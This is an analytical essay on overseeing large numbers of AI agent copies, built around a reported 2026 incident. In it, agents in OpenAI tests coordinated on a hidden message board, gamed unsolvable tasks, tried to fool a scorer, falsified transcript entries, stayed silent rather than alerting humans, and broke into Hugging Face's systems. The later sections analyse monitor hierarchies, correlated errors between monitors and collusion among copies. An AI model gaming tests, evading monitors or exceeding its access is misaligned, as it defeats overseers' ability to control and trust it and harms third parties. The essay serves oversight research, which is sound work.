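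METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on what the investigators call a message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

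The trouble seems to have started with tasks that had no solution. According to OpenAI, none of its models has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so hundreds of them spent the next few days trying to fool it. OpenAI had no such check in place, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

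The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Agents also persuaded others that had nearly used up their computing budgets to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but teach the rest something. Several of these volunteers crashed their own runs. An overseer who saw only the actions in one of those runs would probably mistake it for an ordinary failure.

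Agents began looking for material on Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one of them got into the company's systems and shared the method, and hundreds of others dropped their work to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after running their first command on a single Hugging Face machine, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

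A monitor that read one transcript at a time would probably have detected that something was wrong in this joint attack, but it would not have shown how many agents were involved or how they had divided the work. Some runs did look minor on their own. One only read results that other agents had already taken from Hugging Face's machines, and never touched those machines itself. But many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. OpenAI later tested an automated reviewer, which it offers to users of its coding agent, on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

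The overseer could not rely on the agents to report one another. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to do so.

Some agents behaved alike even without communicating. Two of them invented the same way of organising messages about five hours apart, apparently independently. Agents also seemed to understand messages with very little context. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Reading the board would not reveal this kind of agreement until the agents acted on it.

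### What it took to understand the attack

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits in late July and August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had the messages from the board and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

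OpenAI raised the investigators' reading limit in two steps, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens (an illustrative figure), reading all 1,300 once would take 2.7 hours at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest. The investigators had an AI model go through the full set 12 times, looking for a different behaviour each time. At the lowest limit, that would have taken more than 32 hours of a two-day visit.

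The investigators built a rough index of messages instead of comparing the transcripts in pairs. At 5 million tokens per transcript, the 844,350 pairs would come to 8.4 trillion tokens, which would take two weeks to read at the highest limit. To build the index, an AI model went through each transcript in sections and picked out up to five important messages the agent had written and ten it had read in each section. The investigators then matched writers with readers, which let them follow a project from one agent to the next. The index contained about 110,000 messages, more than the agents had sent, probably in large part because it included failed attempts to post.

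Finding the right transcripts was difficult too. OpenAI initially provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which were about the attack, and found the senders of only three of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

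For the last visit, OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the message board and found 1,196. METR estimates that the agents in the combined set posted well over 95% of the messages. Searching each run for signs of intrusion may therefore miss most of a group that a search for its shared channel would find. But the comparison is biased toward the channel search, because the investigators measured completeness by counting messages on that channel. An agent that joined the attack without using the board would not appear in the figures.

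The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. METR describes these agents as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also could not rule out deliberate deception by the agents, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

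About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small test. An early search for deception had missed the falsification entirely. Monitoring copies together does not solve this problem, because an index built from falsified transcripts is also inaccurate.

Hugging Face's staff asked leading AI models to help them reconstruct the attack. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the models refused because their safeguards did not distinguish between defenders and attackers. The METR team ran into similar safeguards at first, and OpenAI had to switch them off.

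METR's account covers only part of the episode. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The questions did not cover the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR states that its report describes or at least flags every important removal. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

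### The cost of noticing

The $400,000 paid for reconstructing what happened, which takes much more work than noticing that something is wrong. The investigators wanted to know the agents' motives, which of them had worked together, and the order of events. They had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts recorded only when each run started and ended. OpenAI could have recorded the time of every action for almost nothing.

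The same figures give a rough cost for routine monitoring. The $400,000 covered 12 readings of the full set and much else, so one reading cost at most about $33,000 on average, or $26 per transcript. If these runs cost $100 to $1,000 each, like the mathematical runs of similar length, a single reading would add between 3% and 26% to the cost of a run. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% for its current monitoring falls within that range.

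A routine monitor would have to read every transcript, because there would be no way to know in advance which 1,300 mattered. If there were 30,000 of similar length, reading them would cost up to $780,000, nearly twice as much as the investigation. But running those agents would have cost $3 million to $30 million.

Watching the message board would have been far cheaper. The agents posted about 63,000 messages, not counting files, in the period METR studied. If each had 100 tokens, a monitor that charges $1 per million tokens could read them all for about $6. A single message was enough to show that the isolation had failed, because these agents were not supposed to communicate. An overseer would not have needed to understand the messages, many of which the investigators found hard to follow without the surrounding transcripts. In OpenAI's timeline, the first message of the July run came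 about 60 hours before agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems.

The $6 estimate assumes that the overseer knows where the messages are. The agents also used several smaller channels, some of them outside OpenAI's systems. They used a different method in July than in May and June, so a program written to detect the earlier messages might have missed the later ones. The check is also harder when copies are supposed to cooperate, as OpenAI trains its models to do, because the monitor then has to judge what the messages mean.

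### When OpenAI first noticed

Some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using message boards well before the attack. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | Staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop |
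| 5 July | Heavy use by agents had crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

So two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders had identified the test, the agents and the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the board, or did not see its significance, when the service crashed in early July. A monitor that read every transcript might have given them a clearer picture, but the company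 already had enough information on 27 June to stop the run.

One explanation is that OpenAI treated the problem as a security fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The response to the crash in early July fits this account. Staff closed the security holes they had found and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new ones.

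Haste may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. If that is right, OpenAI was avoiding delay more than the expense of a monitor. Delay hurts a company racing its competitors, and the monitoring overhead doesn't include it.

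OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That system examines agents' reasoning and actions, so it would not have needed to compare thousands of transcripts. OpenAI reached this conclusion in hindsight, after studying the runs. An alert would have prevented the attack only if the people who received it had stopped the agents, and on 27 June they let the agents continue.

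## Can the overseer multiply its monitors too?

An overseer faced with thousands of agents can run thousands of monitors, because an AI monitor is as easy to copy as the agents. Missile defenders similarly wanted one rocket to carry many small interceptors, and the United States has been trying to build such a weapon for about twenty years.

### Several interceptors on one rocket

The interceptors that now protect the United States from long-range missiles each carry one kill vehicle, a small craft with sensors and thrusters that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. If a rocket carried v kill vehicles and each could reach a different target, the cost-exchange ratio would become

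m·n·c / (v·C).

Here m is the number of warheads on the attacking missile, n is the number of kill vehicles sent at each warhead, c is the price of a loaded interceptor and C is the price of the missile. In the earlier example, a ten-warhead missile cost 150 units and the defender sent two kill vehicles at each warhead. For the defender to have the advantage, an interceptor with one kill vehicle had to cost less than 7.5 units, and one with ten had to cost less than 75.

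In 2006 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency announced that its Multiple Kill Vehicle would add a "volume kill capability" as early as 2013. Stars and Stripes described the concept as a "bandolier" of eight to 20 miniature interceptors that would destroy decoys as well as missiles. The programme received about $283 million for fiscal year 2009, but the next budget request included no money for it, according to the Arms Control Association (2009).

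Patrick O'Reilly (2009), the agency's director, told Congress that the country did not need the weapon against "rogue" states, and that developing it would take a long time and involve major technical problems. He wanted to hit missiles earlier in flight instead, before they could release decoys. The defender would then have time to see whether the first shot had worked, and would need fewer interceptors.

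The agency returned to the idea in 2015 with a Multi-Object Kill Vehicle. It gave three companies $9 million each to develop concepts, and later gave Lockheed Martin a $53 million contract to work on the riskiest technology, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But CSIS's *A New Generation of Homeland Missile Defense Interceptors* says Congress repeatedly rejected plans for the weapon, and Inside Defense reported that the agency's budget request for 2020 cut its funding to zero.

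The current attempt is the Next Generation Interceptor, which will also carry several kill vehicles. GAO's *Next Generation Interceptor Program Should Take Steps to Reduce Risk* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, says the Pentagon's cost office estimated that 20 of these interceptors, plus some for testing, would cost more than $17 billion to develop, build and operate. That is about $850 million each, though each additional one would cost less because the total includes development. The military wanted the first by 2028. In August 2026 the programme was 18 months behind schedule, and Lockheed Martin expected to finish the design by the end of the year and have interceptors in service by 2030 (Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026)).

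Much of the difficulty is physical. Engineers have to shrink a kill vehicle until several fit on one rocket, and the kill vehicles have to communicate so that they don't all chase the same target. An overseer who wants ten more monitors only needs the chips to run them on, but each new monitor has the same flaws as the first.

### A monitor for every part of a system

Software engineers have started to multiply monitors in this way to catch faults in their systems. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes an Anthropic team that assigned a separate copy of Claude to each component of a system for storing code. Each copy, which the team calls a "superfan", checks its component's charts and logs for anything strange. The team reports that the superfans detect subtle problems that ordinary alerts miss.

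Congdon argues that if tokens are cheap enough, agents can investigate every suspicious line in a log, including those engineers would never have time to read. In Congdon's prototype, an agent reads a program's code and writes a plan for monitoring it. An ordinary program carries out the plan, and another agent investigates whatever it flags before a person gets involved. This setup produced cleaner results than an agent monitoring continuously, and used far fewer tokens. So an overseer may not need a model to watch every copy all the time if a model can write a simple program to do most of the monitoring.

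Congdon gives no error rates. Deliberate misconduct by an agent could also be much harder to write a plan for than a server fault, because the agent may try to hide it.

### Supervisors for the supervisors

With enough monitors, someone has to check the monitors as well. Suppose each supervisor watches s units, which are copies in the lowest layer and other supervisors in the layers above. For N copies, the first layer needs N/s supervisors, the second N/s² and so on, up to a single one at the top. The total is

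N/s + N/s² + … + 1 = (N − 1)/(s − 1),

or about N/(s − 1). With 10,000 copies and ten units per supervisor, the layers contain 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 supervisors, or 1,111 in all.

| Copies | Supervisors if each watches 10 | Layers | Supervisors if each watches 100 | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 4 | 101 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 6 | 10,101 | 3 |

The number of supervisors grows in proportion to the number of copies, but the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of that number, so supervising the supervisors adds little. If each supervisor oversees ten units, 10,000 copies need 1,111 supervisors, and only 111 of those are in the upper layers.

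The cost depends on how much the supervisors read. In the earlier example, a run cost $20 and reading its transcript cost $2. If only the first layer reads the transcripts and sends short reports upward, monitoring costs slightly more than $2 per run. If every layer rereads every transcript, four layers cost $8 per run and six cost $12. The total cost then grows in proportion to N × log N, like the number of interceptors needed against a large attack.

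Short reports take less work to review, but they can lose information at every layer. If each layer passes on 95% of the real problems it receives, 81% get through four layers and 74% get through six. Fewer layers would lose less, but each supervisor would have more to watch and might miss more.

Mistakes also matter more in higher layers. With ten units per supervisor, a first-layer supervisor is responsible for ten copies and a third-layer supervisor for 1,000. If a third-layer supervisor dismisses a real warning, the work of the supervisors below it is wasted. Something like this happened among people at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, when staff knew that agents were using a message board but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know or did not see why it mattered.

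An overseer can reduce this risk by having the most serious alerts sent directly to the highest level of review and by auditing a random sample of the monitors' reports. As with audits of the copies, the number of reports to check does not depend on the number of monitors.

### How large should a monitored team be?

In the pyramid, the number of copies to run is already fixed. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) uses a model from the economics of employment in which the system's designer chooses the number of agents and the monitoring together.

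In Ray's model, n identical agents each choose how much effort e to make, at a cost to themselves of ½ce². The designer cannot see what each agent does and has only a noisy measure of the team's output:

y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + noise.

The model assumes that doubling the number of agents more than doubles the variance of the noise. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus of b for every unit of y. The agents dislike uncertain pay, so the designer has to compensate them when the measure is noisy. For an AI agent, "pay" can mean any reward it responds to. Ray suggests that an AI agent might avoid risk because a low payoff could use up its budget and shut it down.

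If monitoring gets harder, the designer can weaken the bonus or run fewer agents. Ray found that the best team is always smaller when the measure is noisier. If the variance of the noise is proportional to n^γ, where n is the number of agents and γ is above 1, the designer should shrink the team and leave the bonus unchanged. With γ = 2, for example, quadrupling the variance at any given team size halves the size of the best team.

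Ray then adds a supervisor, which may be an AI, that can reduce the noise at a cost of k per unit of monitoring. Cheaper supervision makes a larger team worthwhile. With γ = 2, halving k doubles the best team size. Ray's formulas also imply that at this size the designer spends

q²(γ − 1) / (4γ²c)

on monitoring for each agent, where q is the price of a unit of output. The number of agents does not appear in this expression, so monitoring costs the same per agent in a large team as in a small one. Compared with the agents' own cost of effort, the monitoring overhead is 1/(2(γ − 1)), or 50% with γ = 2 and 25% with γ = 3. These percentages leave out the compensation for uncertain pay.

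That result holds only if the designer chooses the best team size. With γ = 2, a team four times that size is so hard to measure that the best bonus falls to zero and the agents have no reason to work. In this model, the overseer keeps monitoring manageable partly by limiting the number of agents.

Ray also shows that the best supervisors should watch the best workers, because productive agents gain more from accurate measurement. Suppose γ = 2, and a company has two teams and two supervisors. One team has half the effort cost c of the other, and one supervisor has half the monitoring cost k of the other. Putting the better supervisor in charge of the better team produces 70% more total profit than the opposite arrangement. An overseer worried about harm has another reason to match them this way, since a more capable agent can usually do more damage.

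In the model, agents can work too little but cannot cause a disaster, so the worst a badly monitored team can do is produce less. Supervisors can also monitor too little, but they do not lie or help the workers deceive the designer. Ray acknowledges that the model assumes agents are identical and respond only to financial incentives, and leaves testing the results in practice to future research.

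It is reasonable to assume that noise grows as agents are added if they write one large program together, since it may be hard to tell which agent introduced a fault. The assumption is less reasonable when every copy works alone and leaves its own transcript, because adding a copy does not make the other transcripts harder to read.

### Reviewers cannot be copied

OpenAI's layers of monitoring end with people, and a company cannot copy a trained reviewer. The number of reviewers it needs depends mainly on false alarms. If a share q of runs are bad and the monitor flags a share f of the good ones, the number of false alarms for each bad run is

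f·(1 − q)/q.

If 1 run in 100,000 is bad and the false alarm rate is 1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms for every bad run. The table is based on the assumption that a person spends an hour on each false alarm.

| Runs per day | Bad runs per day | Hours of review at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
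| 10,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Review hours grow in proportion to the number of runs, so review takes the same share of the budget at every scale. Ten million runs at $20 each cost $200 million, and 100,000 hours of review at $50 an hour cost $5 million, or 2.5% of that. Finding the reviewers is harder than paying them. Completing 100,000 hours of review in one day would take 12,500 people working eight hours each, all able to follow what an expert agent did. A developer with enough chips could double its number of agents in an afternoon, but it could not double its trained staff that quickly.

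If the company has only ten reviewers, they can handle 80 flags a day. The false alarm rate then has to fall as fast as the number of runs rises, to 0.008% at a million runs a day and 0.0008% at ten million. The earlier OpenAI monitor, which covered tens of millions of coding runs, raised at most one alert per 10,000 runs. At a million runs a day, that would still produce up to 100 hours of review.

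Reviewers may also get worse at the job if nearly everything they see is harmless. If the monitor catches 90% of bad runs and flags 1% of good ones, a reviewer who handles eight flags a day will see a bad run about once every 140 working days. Engineers call this inattention "alert fatigue," and Congdon lists it as one reason automatic monitoring of software worked poorly before AI agents.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to flag only runs with a higher suspicion score, but the monitor then misses more bad runs. Suppose the scores of good runs and bad runs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and bad runs score 3 points higher on average. A threshold that flags 1% of good runs catches 75% of bad ones. Raising the threshold until it flags only 0.01% of good runs cuts the share of bad runs caught to 24%.

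A second automatic check does much better, at least if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. Suppose it reads only the flagged runs, clears 99% of the false alarms and recognises 90% of the bad runs. Reviewers then have ten false alarms for each bad run instead of 1,000. If the first monitor also catches 90%, the two together catch 81% of bad runs. The second check reads only 1% of all runs, so at $2 per reading it adds about two cents to the average cost of monitoring a run.

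### Harmless runs as decoys

A good run that looks suspicious takes up a reviewer's time much as a decoy takes up an interceptor. In the earlier missile example, the attacker built one decoy for each of its ten warheads. Here the overseer faces 1,000 false alarms for each bad run, and they come from ordinary work without anyone having to build them.

False alarms do the overseer much less harm, though. A missile defender who fires at a decoy uses up an interceptor, perhaps the last one, while a reviewer who checks a harmless run loses an hour and can move on to the next. The overseer also has time for a second look, whereas the missile defender has only minutes to decide.

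Waiting helps both the overseer and the missile defender tell real threats from false ones. An agent's suspicious first steps often make sense once it has finished, just as light decoys fall behind the warheads once they reach the atmosphere. But by the time the agent finishes, a bad run may have done its damage.

The overseer writes the agents' instructions, which gives it an option that a missile defender lacks. It can tell them to use standard tools, ask before deleting anything and explain unusual steps. If the good copies follow these rules, fewer of them will look like bad ones. But the rules may slow the agents down, and an outsider running copies of the same model has no reason to follow them.

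### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Calculations of how much a second check helps usually assume that the monitors fail independently. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Using another company's model for the second check should help, though models from different companies also share many mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs were different.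 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

A model that checks other models can miss errors it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer, so it overrated the less accurate models. The effect was stronger for models from its own company.

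More judges therefore add less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. The number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where φ is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 2.18. If the correlation stays the same, a hundred judges are worth about 2.5, and no number of them is worth more than 1/φ, or 2.56.

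All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. An overseer who reviewed a run whenever any of nine such monitors flagged it would still miss about 5% of the cases.

A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with AI systems called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at settings that used more computation, and combining the two kinds in a cascade gained little. The results don't show why. The models may share training material, or the human ratings used as the correct answers may have been inconsistent.

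Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is the overlap that independent checkers would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. The researchers tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims, using both the models' written answers and probes that read their activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

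The table applies these correlations to two monitors that each miss 10% of bad runs and flag 1% of good ones. The middle column assumes that one flag is enough to start a review. The last column assumes that both monitors have to flag a run and that 1 run in 100,000 is bad.

| Correlation between errors | Bad runs that both miss | False alarms per bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
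| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% | 267 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% | 366 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 1,000 |

Even with a correlation of 0.36, a second check removes nearly two thirds of the false alarms, so it is well worth a few cents. But it is far less useful than an independent check would be, and switching to a model from a different family recovers only a small part of the difference. These correlations come from judging whether claims are true, and they could be higher or lower for real monitors, which judge agents' transcripts.

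Gorbett and colleagues found even less benefit from mixing families when they counted shared mistakes directly. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families accepted 8.9%. With another type of probe, mixing families slightly raised the rate of shared mistakes, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows how this can happen. Two monitors with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36 are both wrong 9.8% of the time. Replacing one of them with a model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the shared error to 8.2%. If the replacement is slightly less accurate, with an error rate of 22%, the shared error rises to 8.7%. Keeping both monitors in the same family but lowering their error rates to 15% would reduce the shared error to 6.8%.

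Shared mistakes in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29% of false claims, depending on the pair of monitors, so an overseer should test particular pairs instead of assuming that different brands are enough.

Testing pairs of monitors normally requires examples with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that does not. Each model judges two opposite claims, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. An overseer could similarly ask two monitors whether an action was authorised and, separately, whether it was unauthorised. But the check cannot detect a shared mistake if each monitor's two answers are consistent, so a model trained to be consistent can pass while still being wrong.

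The researchers also trained detectors to pick out shared mistakes among the claims that two models accepted. On familiar kinds of data, the best one ranked a shared mistake above a correct agreement 82% of the time. On new kinds of data, the detectors scored only 64 to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model that reviews its own work has a further weakness. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves, especially when they have just generated it. Developers can miss this if they test a monitor on transcripts written by people or other models, because it may do well on those and worse on its own actions. A separate copy that isn't told who wrote the transcript avoids part of the problem, but it may still recognise its own style. Developers therefore need to test a monitor on the output of the model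 it will watch.

### Would the copies protect one another?

Monitors can make correlated mistakes without intending to deceive. If they deliberately ignored misconduct by agents running the same model, adding more monitors would be useless. METR's investigators had to consider this possibility when they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which other copies had taken part.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails. He is responding to the view that very capable systems would inevitably collude, which would make it pointless to have them check one another. He needs only one workable arrangement to refute that view, even if others would fail.

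Drexler mainly proposes giving different systems different jobs. Some propose plans and others criticise them, or some design a product and others test it. He accepts that copies of one model are a special case, since they will give the same deceptive answer to the same question and might give answers that support each other when the questions are different. He therefore argues that, for some purposes, the overseer should treat any number of copies as a single source of information.

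Other measures can work even on copies. If the overseer restricts what the copies can send one another, they cannot coordinate plans that depend on new shared knowledge. Without a common clock, they cannot time their actions to coincide. The overseer can also save a copy's state and rerun it many times from that point, changing the situation slightly each time. A copy that lies in one run then risks contradicting itself in another.

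Suppose each monitor has a 90% chance of covering up a certain kind of misconduct. If 20 monitors decide independently, the chance that all of them cover it up is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 90%. One honest report can expose a conspiracy, which makes it hard for varied monitors to sustain one, but identical copies may all stay silent.

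Critics reply that copies might cooperate without exchanging messages. If a copy reasons that the others think exactly as it does, it can act on the expectation that they will make the same choice. Restricting messages would not prevent this. Systems connected to the internet may also find channels that the overseer has not blocked, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Language models learn from much of the same text, so even different models may know enough to predict one another. One large model may also do some jobs better than a group of specialised ones, which gives developers a reason not to separate the roles.

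One critic also objected to Drexler's standard of proof, arguing that a developer choosing among real designs needs to know how likely each one is to work, not just that some safe arrangement exists. The critic thought collusion among copies was reasonably likely and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that likelihoods matter. He replied that his arrangements can be combined with efforts to make each system trustworthy, and that relying on a single copy, or on many copies of one system, is riskier than anything he has proposed.

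A broader objection is that using one poorly understood AI system to restrain another is likely to fail in unforeseen ways. Defenders reply that engineers regularly build reliable machines from unreliable parts. A storage system can keep several copies of a file and recover it when one disk fails, and extra safeguards help as long as they do not all fail together. But engineers have a mathematical theory of how many errors a storage code can correct, and they can usually treat disk failures as random. No comparable theory covers AI monitors, and the measured correlations between models show that their failures are far from independent.

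The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether monitors would protect agents running the same model. The agents in the Hugging Face attack stayed silent, but this is weak evidence that monitors would too, because nobody had assigned those agents to monitor. OpenAI's automated reviewer later flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

An overseer can test its own monitors by mixing transcripts of known misconduct into their normal work and counting how many they report. Real transcripts, such as those from the Hugging Face attack, would be better than invented ones, which a capable monitor might recognise as a test. If copies of the monitored model report fewer of these transcripts than other monitors of similar accuracy, the overseer has a reason to stop using them to monitor that model, whether the cause is collusion or a shared blind spot.

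## Can one action stop all the copies at once?

The defences examined so far deal with warheads or copies one by one, after the attacker or developer has multiplied them. Missile planners have also tried to destroy the missile while its engines are burning and all its warheads are still on board, which they call boost-phase defence. An AI developer can likewise affect every copy by correcting, testing, restricting or withdrawing the model.

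### Destroying a missile before its warheads separate

If a defender fires n interceptors at a missile during the boost phase, the cost-exchange ratio is n·c / C, where c is the price of an interceptor and C the price of the missile. The number of warheads does not matter. In the earlier example, a ten-warhead missile cost 150 units, and firing two 20-unit interceptors at each warhead gave a ratio of 2.67. Firing two at the missile before it releases its warheads costs 40 units, for a ratio of 0.27.

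The difficulty is reaching the missile in time. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines how the United States might stop missiles from North Korea. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. Sensors need about 45 seconds to detect the launch and another 20 to work out the missile's course, which leaves 220 seconds to hit it while a hit is still useful. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds and leaves only about 120.

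Interceptors on ships or drones off the Korean coast would have to chase the missile as it flew inland over China. The study found no safe position from which even a fast, automatically fired interceptor could catch a Hwasong-18 launched from northern North Korea in time to save Boston.

Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over the launch site, but they keep moving, and at any moment most of them are over some other part of the world. The number a defender needs in orbit for each one within range is the absentee ratio. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate it with a model from 1990. In simplified form,

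absentee ratio = A / (π·v²·(b − d)²).

A is the area of the Earth's surface that the interceptors pass over, v is an interceptor's speed, b is the missile's burn time and d is the delay before the defender fires. An interceptor can travel v·(b − d) before the burn ends, so the denominator is the area within its reach. Halving the time available, b − d, quadruples the number of interceptors needed.

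For example, suppose a missile burns for 100 seconds and the defender fires after 30. An interceptor moving at 4 kilometres a second can travel 280 kilometres before the burn ends. To keep one interceptor in range, a defence covering latitudes up to the northern edge of North Korea needs about 1,400 in orbit. Against four such missiles launched together, it needs more than 5,000. North Korea may not be able to build a missile that burns so quickly. Stein and colleagues chose this example to show how much burn time matters.

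The American Physical Society's estimates for North Korea's existing missiles are as follows.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit if they fire automatically | Interceptors in orbit with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

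These figures assume that every interceptor works and that Alaska and some northern cities are left undefended. The society put the initial cost of the 5,500-interceptor system at $100 to $180 billion, or $10 to $18 billion for each missile in the attack. Another missile would cost North Korea about $20 million, so the ratio of defence cost to missile cost is between 500 and 900. The society rounds this to 1,000 and considers the defence highly unfavourable even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

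Boost-phase defence therefore avoids having to multiply interceptors by the number of warheads and convincing decoys on each missile, but a defender with interceptors in orbit has to multiply them by the absentee ratio instead. If interceptors cost the same in both cases, orbit is cheaper only when the absentee ratio is smaller than the number of warheads and decoys per missile. With 400 interceptors in orbit for each one in range, two shots at the 150-unit missile would require 800 interceptors and raise the cost ratio from 0.27 to 107.

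New interceptors move into range about every 200 seconds, which helps the defender. Missiles launched further apart than that are no harder to stop than a single one, but the attacker chooses when to launch.

The defender also can't wait for the warheads to start separating. Stein and colleagues give the example of a Soviet SS-18 that takes 600 seconds to release ten warheads. An interceptor that hits it after 595 seconds stops only the last warhead from reaching its target, and even that one would probably land somewhere in the United States. By the formula, an extra 100 seconds to intercept a missile that burns for 245 seconds would cut the number of interceptors needed by more than half, but many of the warheads would already have been released.

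### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump ordered a new attempt at boost-phase defence in January 2025, as part of a national missile defence now called Golden Dome. The latest official estimate, from the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), is that his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

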